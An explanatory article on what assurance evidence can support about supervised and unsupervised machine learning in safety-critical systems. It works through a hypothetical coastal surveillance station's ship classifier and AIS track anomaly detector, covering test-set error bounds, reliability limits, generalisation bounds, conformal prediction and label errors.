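# What supervised and unsupervised machine learning can guarantee in defence, security and other safety-critical systems

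## What are supervised and unsupervised learning, and what does it mean to assure a system?

Machine learning is a way of making software by having a computer fit a mathematical model to data, instead of writing out rules by hand as in a traditional program. In *supervised learning*, each item of training data comes with a *label*, the correct answer, which a person has usually attached. In *unsupervised learning*, the data have no labels, and the computer looks for structure such as groups, typical patterns, or items that fit no pattern. Armed forces, aviation firms and operators of other safety-critical systems have uses for both, but they need grounds to trust a model before they rely on it. Those grounds depend heavily on whether anyone had the correct answers to begin with.

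An imaginary coastal surveillance station, with parts similar to systems that researchers have built, can illustrate both kinds of learning. A camera on the headland photographs passing ships, and a supervised *ship classifier* sorts each photograph into one of five classes: cargo ship, tanker, ferry, fishing boat or patrol boat. The station also receives Automatic Identification System (AIS) radio messages, in which ships report their identity, position, speed and course. An unsupervised *track anomaly detector* scores how unusual each vessel's track is, and an operator looks at the tracks with high scores.

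### How the station trains its two models

For the classifier, the engineers collect perhaps 20,000 photographs, pay people who know ships to label every one, and divide them into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The engineers use the validation set to check whether the model has learned the wrong thing. *AI, Data Science and Machine Learning*, a beginner's guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), gives the example of a model that should find tanks but becomes sensitive to green things in general. The engineers keep the test set aside until the end and use it only to measure performance, which is why it is called a *held-out test set*. No photograph may appear in more than one set. Dstl compares breaking this rule to seeing the same question in the real exam as in the mock exam.

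The model begins as a formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, set more or less at random. The computer feeds in a photograph of a cargo ship, and the model outputs five probabilities, one per class. Suppose it gives "cargo ship" 0.30. A *cost function* turns the gap between this output and the label into a single number. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, here −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. If the model had given 0.80, the cost would have been 0.22, and a probability of 1 would have made it 0. The learning algorithm calculates which way to change each parameter to lower the cost, changes them all a little, and repeats this over the training set many times. The engineers then freeze the parameters, and from then on the classifier only maps new photographs to classes.

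Choosing a cost function is a decision about safety. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that some applications can treat all wrong outputs as equally bad, while others need to avoid particular errors above all, such as reading a stop sign as a 50 mph speed limit. If the station cares most about not overlooking patrol boats, the engineers can penalise that mistake more heavily than a mix-up between ferries and cargo ships. They can do this only because the labels show which mistake the model made.

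The detector starts from a year of AIS records in which nobody has marked any track as innocent or suspicious. Raw positions do not reveal much, so the engineers derive further quantities from them. In *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection*, Gocer, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) used real US records to compute the distance and time between successive positions, the speed these imply, the difference between the implied and reported speeds, and the rate of turn. For instance, if a ship's position changes by 10 kilometres between two messages ten minutes apart, its implied speed is 60 kilometres an hour, or 32 knots. If it reported 12 knots, the 20-knot difference points to a faulty sensor, a false position or a ship that is hiding something.

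The station's detector is an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each track into a few numbers and then rebuilds the track from them. Its cost function is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original track and the rebuilt one. The learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce this error, as it did for the classifier. A few numbers cannot hold every detail, so the network becomes good at rebuilding the kinds of track that recur in the data and poor at rebuilding the rest. Once the network is trained, the station uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score and flags any track that scores above a threshold somebody has chosen.

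Anomaly detection of this sort is one of three main unsupervised tasks. The others are *clustering*, which sorts items into groups whose members are similar in some respect, and *dimension reduction*, which replaces many measurements per item with a few that preserve most of the variation. Real systems combine these tasks. *STCAD* (Hage, Schiøtz and colleagues, 2026) encoded the tracks in a year of national AIS data, which comprised billions of messages, then clustered them and treated as irregular any track that had a high reconstruction error or fell outside every cluster.

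Their encoder learned by predicting hidden pieces of the tracks. This is *self-supervised* learning, the method behind today's large general-purpose models. *Semi-supervised* learning uses labelled and unlabelled data together. In *reinforcement learning*, by contrast, a program acts in an environment and adjusts itself according to rewards.

### What the cost function measures

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defines the two kinds of learning by their cost functions in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02. In supervised learning the cost function measures the difference between the model's output and the expected output, that is, the label. In unsupervised learning it "indicates whether the ML model has converged to a stable solution". Converged means that further rounds of adjustment no longer change much. (The text is under revision: EASA (2026) put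 a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, out for comment until 12 August 2026.)

The definition of unsupervised learning is rough. An autoencoder's cost function measures something definite, the reconstruction error, but Gocer and colleagues' method, the *isolation forest*, does not converge on anything. It cuts the data at random values of randomly chosen quantities and counts how many cuts it takes to separate one record from all the others. Unusual records take fewer cuts. The score is 2 to the power −E/c, where E is the average number of cuts for that record and c is a constant that depends on the sample size, so a record with E equal to c scores 0.5 and one that separates almost at once scores close to 1. EASA also writes that the algorithm adjusts the parameters to increase the model's "accuracy" in both kinds of learning, which is odd, because without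 labels there are no correct answers to measure accuracy against.

EASA's definition is right, though, on the point that matters for assurance. A stable solution, a low reconstruction error and a short path through a random tree are all defined without reference to what the station wants. Suppose the engineers stop compressing the tracks and let the autoencoder pass every measurement straight through. It can then copy its input perfectly. The solution is stable and the cost function falls to zero, its best possible value, but the detector is worthless because every track scores as normal, including the smuggler's. Clustering has the same defect, since giving each vessel its own cluster reduces the distance between members and cluster centres to zero.

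Sensible engineers avoid such extremes by using judgement from outside the cost function. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) addresses the problem that autoencoders often ignore context and so flag tracks of little relevance. A person has to supply the knowledge that vessel type matters, because a slow, looping track is normal for a fishing boat but strange for a tanker. Adding vessel type and navigational status improved performance, and even a standard autoencoder gave more relevant results once each context had its own threshold.

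Someone also has to decide what counts as "unusual", and researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) lists five types of abnormal behaviour in AIS data: deviation from a route, unexpected activity, late arrival in port, two vessels approaching closely, and entry into a forbidden zone. Gocer and colleagues also list five: a mismatch in speed, a jump in position, a gap in transmission, an abrupt turn, and any combination of these. The lists hardly overlap, because the first concerns where a ship ought to be and the second mostly concerns whether its messages are physically plausible. A detector that does well on one list could therefore do badly on the other.

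A supervised model can also reach a low loss for bad reasons, such as memorising its training photographs, but engineers can detect this by running the classifier on the held-out test set and counting its errors. EASA asks for separate training, validation and test sets in unsupervised learning as well. Engineers can use that test set to check that the autoencoder rebuilds new tracks about as well as old ones, but not that the tracks with high scores were worth examining.

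Supervised learning can also be used on vessel tracks. *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps* (Oliva, Tomei and Setola, 2026) treats the search for anomalous tracks in the Baltic as a supervised problem, so it can report a test result, an area under the ROC curve of 0.837. This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen anomalous track above a randomly chosen normal one, and guessing would give 0.5. Hage and colleagues, who worked without labels, report in their abstract stable clusters and a clear separation between normal and anomalous behaviour. That may well be true, but it is a different kind of finding from a test result based on labels.

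Developers use unlabelled data mostly because labels are expensive or do not exist. Labelling may take experts or special equipment, as Dstl notes, whereas unlabelled data are comparatively easy to get. A station that has caught three smugglers in ten years has only three labelled examples, and they show only how smugglers who were caught behave.

### Counting errors, and saying where they count

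Suppose that 10,000 tracks pass the station in a month, that ten of them belong to smugglers, and that the detector does this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers (10) | 8 | 2 |
| Ordinary vessels (9,990) | 100 | 9,890 |

The *detection rate* is the share of real threats that the detector flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of ordinary vessels that it flags, here 100 out of 9,990, or about 1%. The *base rate* is the share of all tracks that belong to smugglers, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Nobody can fill in the rows of the table without knowing which vessels were smugglers, so measuring the unsupervised detector's detection rate requires labels even though training it does not.

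Such figures also mean little without the conditions they apply to. EASA defines the *operational design domain* as the operating conditions under which a machine-learning component is specifically designed to function as intended, including limits of environment, geography and time of day. It specifies the relevant parameters, their ranges and distributions, and how they depend on one another. The classifier's domain might be daylight, ships over 10 metres long, and distances up to 8 kilometres in clear air but only 2 kilometres in haze.

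Writing the same document for the detector is harder. According to EASA, this is true of unsupervised learning in general, because there are no labels to help identify which parameters matter, and the engineers will probably need more rounds of revision. The detector's purpose adds another difficulty. EASA calls a data point an *outlier* if it lies outside the range of at least one parameter of the domain. If the domain covers ships travelling at up to 40 knots, a track at 55 knots could be an input the detector was never designed for, or exactly the sort of track the station bought it to find. The engineers have to decide which it is before they can define good performance for the detector.

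### Assurance and its vocabulary

Dstl describes assurance as a compelling case for the trustworthiness of a system or algorithm. The *assurance case* is the logical structure that organises the evidence. Most of that evidence comes from four activities, which everyday speech tends to run together:

- A *test* checks a single, specific function against pass/fail criteria. Does the classifier return an answer within half a second?
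- An *evaluation* combines several tests with experimental use to reach an overall judgement.
- *Verification* checks the system against its specification. Dstl's question for it is "did we build the thing right?"
- *Validation* checks the system against what its user needs: "did we build the right thing?" (The validation set of the machine-learning engineers is something else, and the shared word causes real confusion.)

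Verification needs a specification, and the labels used for training also supply part of one. Dstl observes that training data partly express the requirements, because they tell the developer that pictures like this one belong to class "ferry". The classifier's 20,000 labelled photographs are therefore a kind of specification by example. They are incomplete and perhaps wrong in places, but engineers can check the classifier against them. The detector's year of AIS records contains no such instruction. Its engineers can verify that the software computes reconstruction error correctly, but they need validation to establish whether reconstruction error finds smugglers.

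EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors, similarly describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. The intended function is easy to write down for the classifier but harder for the detector, because flagging unusual tracks and flagging smugglers are different functions, and each needs its own evidence.

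Dstl insists that assurance gives confidence in a system but does not guarantee that it is trustworthy or safe. It also wants the assurance case to include negative evidence from people who have tried to make the system misbehave, and suspects that those who found none did not look hard enough. The amount of evidence needed depends on how likely a failure is, how bad it would be, how many systems will run, and for how long.

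### Four claims that pass for guarantees

People in the field talk of guarantees anyway, and they mean at least four different things by it.

A *statistical bound* limits how often something will happen on new data, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. For example, engineers might be able to say with 95% confidence that the classifier gets at most 7% of photographs wrong. Bounding errors this way requires labels, because somebody has to count the errors. For the detector, the engineers could bound the average reconstruction error on new tracks, but nobody at the station cares about that quantity. The assumptions also matter. EASA's definition of a model's ability to generalise, for example, covers only unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. For now, EASA admits unsupervised learning only at a low development assurance level, the aviation grade that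 sets how rigorous the evidence must be. One reason it gives is that generalisation bounds for unsupervised learning are immature.

A *mathematical proof* covers every input of a specified kind, including inputs that nobody tested. Typically, the aim is to prove that a model is stable, which EASA defines to mean that whenever an input x′ lies within a distance δ of x, the output f(x′) lies within ε of f(x). For the station, this would mean that no small change in the brightness of this photograph will change the classifier's answer from "ferry" to "tanker". Such a proof requires no labels, so in principle it can be given for both models. But it does not establish that the model's output is correct. A classifier that answers "ferry" to every photograph is perfectly stable, and so is a detector that gives every track a score of zero.

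A *record of good process* shows that the developers worked as they should have. Dstl calls this process-based assurance, as opposed to product-based assurance, which examines the finished item. Dstl allows the word guarantee only here, since quality assurance does guarantee that people followed the process. Much of the record covers the same things for both models, such as where the data came from and who could alter them. But one of the best checks Dstl suggests, having several people label the same images and comparing their answers, can't be used for the detector because it has no labels to compare.

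The remaining kind of evidence is *experience in service*. Dstl counts it as valuable product evidence, though it gives only limited weight to a supplier's track record. The classifier's mistakes tend to come to light because an operator can look at the photograph and see that the "tanker" is a ferry. The detector's false alarms also come to light, because a patrol boat crew goes out, finds a fishing boat and records the error. But a smuggler the detector misses doesn't appear in the log unless the police catch him by other means, so two years without a recorded miss don't show whether the detector is good or useless. If the engineers retrain either model, the hours in service belong to the old version, and Dstl advises testing again after every change of data, algorithm or hardware.

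## What does a good test score guarantee about a supervised system?

Suppose the engineers at the coastal station kept 3,000 labelled photographs out of training, and the finished ship classifier gets every one of them right. They can then put an upper limit on how often it is wrong, without knowing anything about how it works. They can't conclude that it never makes mistakes, because a classifier that is wrong once in 10,000 photographs would pass the same test about three times out of four.

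### From a count of errors to a limit on the error rate

Let p be the classifier's true error rate, meaning the share it would get wrong of all the photographs the station might ever take. The chance that it gets one randomly chosen photograph right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n of them right in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, the chance of 3,000 right answers in a row would be 0.99^3000, or about one in twelve trillion, so the engineers can safely rule that value out. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves the equation

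(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With n = 3,000, the engineers can claim an error rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method, not this classifier. Engineers who always set their limits this way will set the limit too low at most one time in twenty.

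If the classifier gets 30 of the 3,000 test cases wrong, its measured error rate is 1%. The exact method finds the true error rate at which there would be a 5% chance of 30 or fewer errors, which gives an upper limit of about 1.4%. Machine learning textbooks often use *Hoeffding's inequality* instead, which allows the true rate to exceed the measured one by at most √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of test cases and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For δ = 0.05 and n = 3,000, the margin is 2.2 percentage points, so the limit is 3.2%. This limit is looser because the formula ignores the measured rate and allows for as much random variation as in a coin toss, while a 1% error rate varies much less. Hoeffding's inequality is convenient in proofs, but the exact method is better for engineers who are only counting right and wrong answers.

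All of this concerns the error rate averaged over all photographs. The station most wants to recognise patrol boats, but if only 60 of the 3,000 photographs show them, classifying all 60 correctly limits the error rate for patrol boats only to about 5%. A classifier that misreads one patrol boat in twenty and nothing else still has an overall error rate of 0.1%, because patrol boats make up 2% of the photographs. To show an error rate below 0.1% for patrol boats, the engineers need 3,000 pictures of them, all classified correctly. They could get these by photographing about 150,000 passing ships or by seeking out patrol boats. If they seek out patrol boats, they should report that result separately. If they want the limits for all five classes to hold at once with 95% confidence, they can set each one at 99%, which changes the 3 in the rule of three to 4.6 and raises the patrol boat limit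 to about 7%.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, notes that the average also hides how serious each error is. A car that misses a pedestrian and a car that brakes for nobody usually count as one error each. Statisticians call a model's true error rate its "risk", but the white paper warns that this has no relation to risk in the safety engineer's sense. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, examines a hypothetical system that uses neural networks to read camera images after touchdown and work out where the aircraft is relative to the runway's centre line. For research purposes, the study puts the system at assurance level A, the most demanding.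 It concludes that analysing such a model in isolation is insufficient, and that developers should connect the model's accuracy and test data to particular hazards of the whole aircraft. For the station, that means reporting the patrol boat figure first.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula needs a fixed model, independent test photographs, the same mix of photographs in use as in the test, and correct labels.

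Using the test set more than once can easily break the first assumption. Say the engineers train 20 versions of the classifier, each of which really gets 0.1% of photographs wrong. Each version has a 5% chance of making no errors on the test. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one makes no errors is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If one does, the engineers will naturally pick it and announce that its error rate is below 0.1%. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by EASA and the Swiss flight-software company Daedalean, accepts that developers may evaluate several models on one test set but warns that they must control this carefully or lose the guarantee.

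The correction is easy if the engineers planned for it. They divide the 5% by 20, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with ln(400), or about 6, and the limit becomes 0.2%. But they can't look at the photographs the classifier got wrong, adjust it until it gets them right, and then quote the new score. Adjusting it this way turns the test set into training data, so they need new photographs to test it again.

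The fixed model also has to be the one used in the field. Developers usually train on powerful machines and then compress the network to fit a smaller computer, storing its weights with fewer digits (*quantisation*) or deleting connections that contribute little (*pruning*), which often involves further training. Even without such changes, two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different results because of rounding. Cima and colleagues discuss proving that the converted model behaves like the original, but conclude that this may be too hard in practice. As a simpler route, they suggest running the converted model on the final hardware, counting its errors there and deriving the guarantee from that count. This works because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the model was produced. The drawback is that flight computers aren't built to process large data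 sets quickly.

Independence means that the result on one photograph does not help predict the result on the next. If the 3,000 photographs are bursts of 30 frames of each of 100 ships, the classifier will tend to get all 30 frames of a ship right or all 30 wrong. The test then provides closer to 100 independent results than 3,000, and a test with no errors supports an upper limit on the error rate nearer 3% than 0.1%. The score would look the same either way, so an assessor has to ask how the photographs were collected. The last two assumptions, that the mix of photographs stays the same and that the labels are correct, fail often enough in practice to need separate discussion.

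### One failure in a billion hours

An error rate of 0.1% may be good enough for a station where an operator looks at the pictures. Aviation and other safety-critical fields require far lower rates of dangerous failure, sometimes below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour of operation. The rule of three applies to hours as well as photographs. If failures occur at a constant rate r, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−rt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/r.

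| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one test rig running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Running a thousand rigs at once would cut the last figure to 342 years, but only if the software stayed the same throughout and the rigs accurately reproduced real operating conditions. A single failure would increase the amount of testing required.

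Two papers from 1993 drew the conclusion for ordinary software. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli (1993) also ruled out two apparent ways to reduce the testing needed. The first was the *reliability growth model*, which extrapolates from the record of faults that developers have found and fixed. Butler and Finelli showed that these models need excessive amounts of testing too. The second was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine the versions' outputs by voting. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, they fail together once in ten billion hours, and each version needs only 300,000 hours of testing. But if just one in a hundred of the first version's failures coincides with a failure of the second,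 they fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. Confirming independence at that level would take as much testing as the direct approach, so the teams would have to assume independence instead of demonstrating it.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) distinguishes between building extremely reliable software and demonstrating that it is reliable, a distinction that also matters for machine learning. It argues that such requirements lie at or beyond the state of the art more often because nobody can demonstrate that a particular product meets them than because nobody can build one that does. The paper also makes the argument in Bayesian terms, in which an assessor holds beliefs about the unknown failure rate. If the assessor starts with no opinion, so that every failure rate is equally plausible, and then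 watches a system run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is t/(t + t), or one half. After a thousand hours without failure, for example, the assessor has only an even chance of seeing a thousand more.

Assessors do start with an opinion, because they know who built the system, how they built it and what analysis it has been through. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses this knowledge without assuming more than the assessor knows. In the version that Strigini and Povyakalo published in 2013, in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, the assessor states only the probability that the software contains no relevant fault. If this is 90%, the method assigns the remaining 10% to whichever failure rate makes the forecast worst. After t failure-free hours, the chance of any failure in the next t hours is then at most 2.6%,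 compared with 50% for the assessor who began with no opinion. So if a fleet has flown safely for ten years, the assessor can make a useful forecast for the next ten.

The weakness of this argument is that its conclusion depends almost entirely on the 90%, which someone has to justify. That may be possible for a short program backed by a mathematical proof, but not for the ship classifier, which got 30 photographs wrong and so certainly contains "faults". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) adapts the approach to self-driving cars, using a prior belief that the failure rate is below a target instead of at zero. This is more realistic, but it leaves open where the belief came from.

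Other replies concern how far the pessimism should extend. Ashmore (2014), writing from Dstl in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though not in all, and that engineers who only follow a standard when they could have quantified reliability may miss chances to reduce risk. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, is inconsistent on the question. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at the top safety level, while another concedes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The top level allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and by the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 300 million hours without such a failure. None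 of these replies overturns the 1993 result. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

Delseny and colleagues explain that safety engineers arrive at a billion hours for an aircraft by measuring the failure rates of components, which fail often enough to count, rather than by counting crashes. The engineers combine these rates using assumptions about how one failure leads to another. They allow for uncertainty by making pessimistic estimates, analysing the same system in several ways and revising the analysis after accidents. The white paper raises the possibility of treating a machine-learning model like a hardware component, with an acceptable error rate in its specification.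 That seems a reasonable use for the 1.4% limit, but converting an error rate per picture into a failure rate per hour is not simple. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a model that gets 0.1% of them wrong makes 36 errors an hour. Whether these errors matter depends on whether they come singly or all together, which the error rate doesn't measure.

### Limits computed from the training data

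A held-out test uses up labelled photographs that could have improved the classifier. For decades theorists have tried to do without such a test by working out how far to trust the error rate on the training data. Their results, called *generalisation bounds*, are upper limits on the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data.

The classical ones rest on the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, which measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of examples for which the model can reproduce every possible assignment of yes/no labels, including absurd ones. A model that draws a straight boundary through data with ten measurements per item has a VC dimension of 11. In the form that Cima and colleagues quote, with probability above 1 − δ the gap is at most

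√( (d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples. For d = 11, n = 14,000 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 8 percentage points. That is a real guarantee, but much weaker than the one from the 3,000 test photographs. The reason is that it has to hold for every model of the given type at once, whichever one the training happens to produce, whereas the test concerns a single model.

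For neural networks, the same formula gives no usable bound. Their VC dimension grows roughly as W × L × ln W, where W is the number of weights and L the number of layers. A network with a million weights in 20 layers, small by present standards, has a VC dimension of about 280 million. Ignoring the constants that the theory leaves unspecified, narrowing the gap to 5 points would take about a trillion labelled photographs. With 14,000, the bound allows any error rate up to 100%, so researchers call it *vacuous*.

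Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* why a cleverer proof would not fix this. They replaced the labels in standard image data with random ones and trained ordinary networks on the result. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, but on new images they could do no better than guessing, which for ten classes means an error rate of 90%. The same networks do well on new images when they train on the true labels. Any bound that takes account only of the type of network and the number of examples has to cover both cases, so it must allow a gap of 90 points between training and test error even for networks trained on the true labels.

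A useful bound therefore has to depend on what the network learned. For a *PAC-Bayes* bound, the engineers choose a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights before they see the data. Training produces a second distribution, concentrated on settings that work well. The bound depends on how far the second distribution is from the first, divided by the number of examples. Roughly, the less detail a network had to absorb to fit its training data, the better the guarantee.

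Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this to compute one of the first non-vacuous bounds for a network with far more weights than training examples. The network had to tell handwritten digits from 0 to 4 apart from those from 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. For one network they could guarantee an error rate below about 16%, while its actual error on test images was 3.4%. This was a breakthrough for theory because earlier bounds had exceeded 100%. It is less impressive as assurance, because simply counting errors on the 10,000 images in the standard test set supports a limit of about 3.7%. The 16% also applies to a network that redraws its weights at random for each image, which is not how anyone would deploy it.

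Later bounds are much tighter, partly because researchers let some of the training data shape the first distribution. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) got within a few per cent on the digits this way in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*. The remaining data then play much the same role as a held-out test set, so the two approaches have become more alike. *Generalization bounds* (2020) set out seven requirements for a good prediction of a network's error and tested a further PAC-Bayes bound against them. The bound wasn't vacuous and followed the effects of data, training-set size and architecture, but it could not capture differences between training algorithms. The evidence was not yet conclusive on whether it was efficient to compute and fully rigorous, and an assessor would want the question of rigour settled first. More recently, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025),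 in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, derived bounds for language models that improve as the models grow, but these limit the average error in predicting the next piece of text, not the rate of wrong answers in a task.

Aviation researchers have applied these bounds to their own problems. Cima and colleagues write that machine learning can be deployed in safety-critical settings at all because it is possible to ensure correct behaviour on unseen data from the right distribution. They allow this guarantee to come from the theory of model complexity, from testing, or from both. At one point they claim that correct data and learning assurance together amount to a mathematical proof that the system is correct, which is too strong. These methods prove a limit on the average error, at a stated confidence, and a system can stay within that limit while misclassifying every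 patrol boat.

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), known as MLEAP, reports experiments by a consortium of Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. The consortium tried selected bounds on small examples and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft surfaces, and replacing the lookup tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones. The bounds were precise enough for moderately sized networks to give confidence that performance on the test data would persist, but they were inconclusive for deep networks. The consortium also warns that some measures of complexity get worse as the network's performance on new data gets better. It advises supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation and careful study of the errors, including how the other 5% are distributed when a model has 95% accuracy.

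The station's engineers can spare 3,000 photographs for testing, so they can get a limit of 1.4% by counting the classifier's errors on them. A bound from the training data would be worth computing only if labels were so scarce that holding any back would ruin the classifier.

### Sets of answers in place of single answers

The guarantees so far concern how often the classifier is wrong over many photographs, but the operator would also like to know how much to trust the answer on the screen. The classifier outputs a probability for each class, but nothing in its training ensures that answers with a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Delseny and colleagues note that people can construct images that cause a network to assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

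*Conformal prediction* offers a way round this. The classifier gives a set of answers instead of one, and the method ensures that the set contains the right answer at a rate the engineers have chosen, say 95%. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities and requires no retraining, only some labelled photographs that played no part in training. With 1,000 such photographs the procedure is this:

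1. The engineers run the classifier on each photograph and note the probability it gives to the correct class. They subtract this from 1 to get a score, so a high score means that the classifier did badly.
2. They sort the 1,000 scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position 951, which is 0.95 × 1,001 rounded up. Suppose it is 0.88.
3. For each new photograph, the classifier's answer is the set of all classes with a probability of at least 1 − 0.88, or 0.12.

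A clear picture of a ferry might get 0.98 for "ferry" and almost nothing for the rest, so the set contains only "ferry". A ship in haze might get 0.50 for "tanker", 0.41 for "cargo ship" and little for anything else, so the operator sees both names.

The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the new photograph and the 1,000 old ones were equally likely to have come in any order. The new photograph's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 positions in the combined ranking. It falls in one of the lowest 951 with a probability of 951/1,001, just over 95%, and in all those cases the correct class is in the set. The proof does not assume that the classifier is any good. A bad classifier has the same 95% guarantee but produces larger sets, and one that has learned nothing will list nearly every class every time. The size of the sets is therefore as important to report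 as the rate.

The 95% is an average over photographs and over the collections of 1,000 photographs that the engineers might have gathered. Averaging over collections matters little here, since the true rate will fall below 94% for only about one collection in thirteen. Averaging over photographs can matter a great deal. If patrol boats are 2% of traffic, the system's sets of possible answers could contain the right answer for 97% of all other ships and for no patrol boats, and the overall rate would still be 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%.

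Barber, Candès and colleagues proved in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (2021) that, without assumptions about the data, no method can promise 95% for every individual input unless it gives answers so broad as to be useless. They also considered a weaker promise, 95% for every group that makes up at least a given share of the inputs. For groups of 2% or more, a crude way to keep this promise is to hold the overall rate of misses to at most 0.1%. Even if all the misses fall on one such group, they then amount to at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues showed that no method can do essentially better. The station would therefore have to run the whole system at 99.9%, and in haze the operator would probably see most of the five classes most of the time.

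Engineers can get a guarantee for each class of ship, such as patrol boats, by setting a separate threshold for each class using only calibration photographs of that class. With 60 photographs of patrol boats, however, the true rate depends noticeably on which photographs were drawn, and about one time in twenty it will be below 90%. A guarantee of 99.9% for patrol boats would take at least 999 photographs of them. For a group nobody named in advance, such as patrol boats seen from astern at dusk, the station still has only a guarantee about the average.

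## When does that guarantee stop holding in use?

The station's engineers counted 30 errors on 3,000 test photographs and concluded, with 95% confidence, that the ship classifier gets at most 1.4% of photographs wrong. That bound holds only if the labels are correct, the test photographs are independent of each other and of the training set, and the station keeps receiving the same mix of photographs as in the test. Each of these conditions can fail without anyone intending harm (deliberate attacks are a separate problem).

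### Wrong labels in the test set

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten of the most widely used test sets for images, text and sound. An algorithm first flagged items whose labels looked wrong given a trained model's predictions. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a random sample of flagged items in the two largest sets. An item counted as mislabelled if fewer than three workers supported the original label. About half of the reviewed items were mislabelled by this standard.

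On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches, and was 6% for ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs. Experts who also checked ImageNet photographs that hadn't been flagged as possibly mislabelled estimated the rate at closer to 20%, though in more than half of the additional cases, both the given label and another label fitted the picture.

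Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 published models on ImageNet. Correcting the labels across the whole test set hardly changed the models' ranking, but on the mislabelled photographs alone it nearly reversed it. The model that came first on the original labels came 29th on the corrected ones, and the model that had come last came first. Part of this reversal is unavoidable, since a prediction that matches a wrong label can't also match the corrected one. But it does show that the larger models had learned the labellers' habits along with the objects. The overall ranking would also change if wrong labels were more common. ResNet-18, a small network, would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled photographs rose from about 3% to 9%.

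Suppose 3% of the station's test labels, or 90 photographs, are wrong. The classifier disagreed with the labels on only 30 photographs, so it gave the same wrong answer as the labellers on at least 60. This could happen if the labellers always mistook small coastal tankers for cargo ships, because the classifier would learn the mistake from the training set and the test would count it as correct. The true error rate on the test set is therefore between 2% and 4%. The engineers' 1.4% is a limit only on how often the classifier disagrees with the labellers.

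Those people also disagree with each other. In the ImageNet check, at least two experts reviewed each photograph, taking over a minute per label on average and looking up classes they didn't know. They agreed on 77% of the photographs at first and settled the rest by discussion. The algorithm had flagged about half of these photographs, so they were harder than average, but they showed everyday things. Disagreement could well be worse for military and intelligence imagery, because an analyst who sees a shape under camouflage netting usually can't check what it is.

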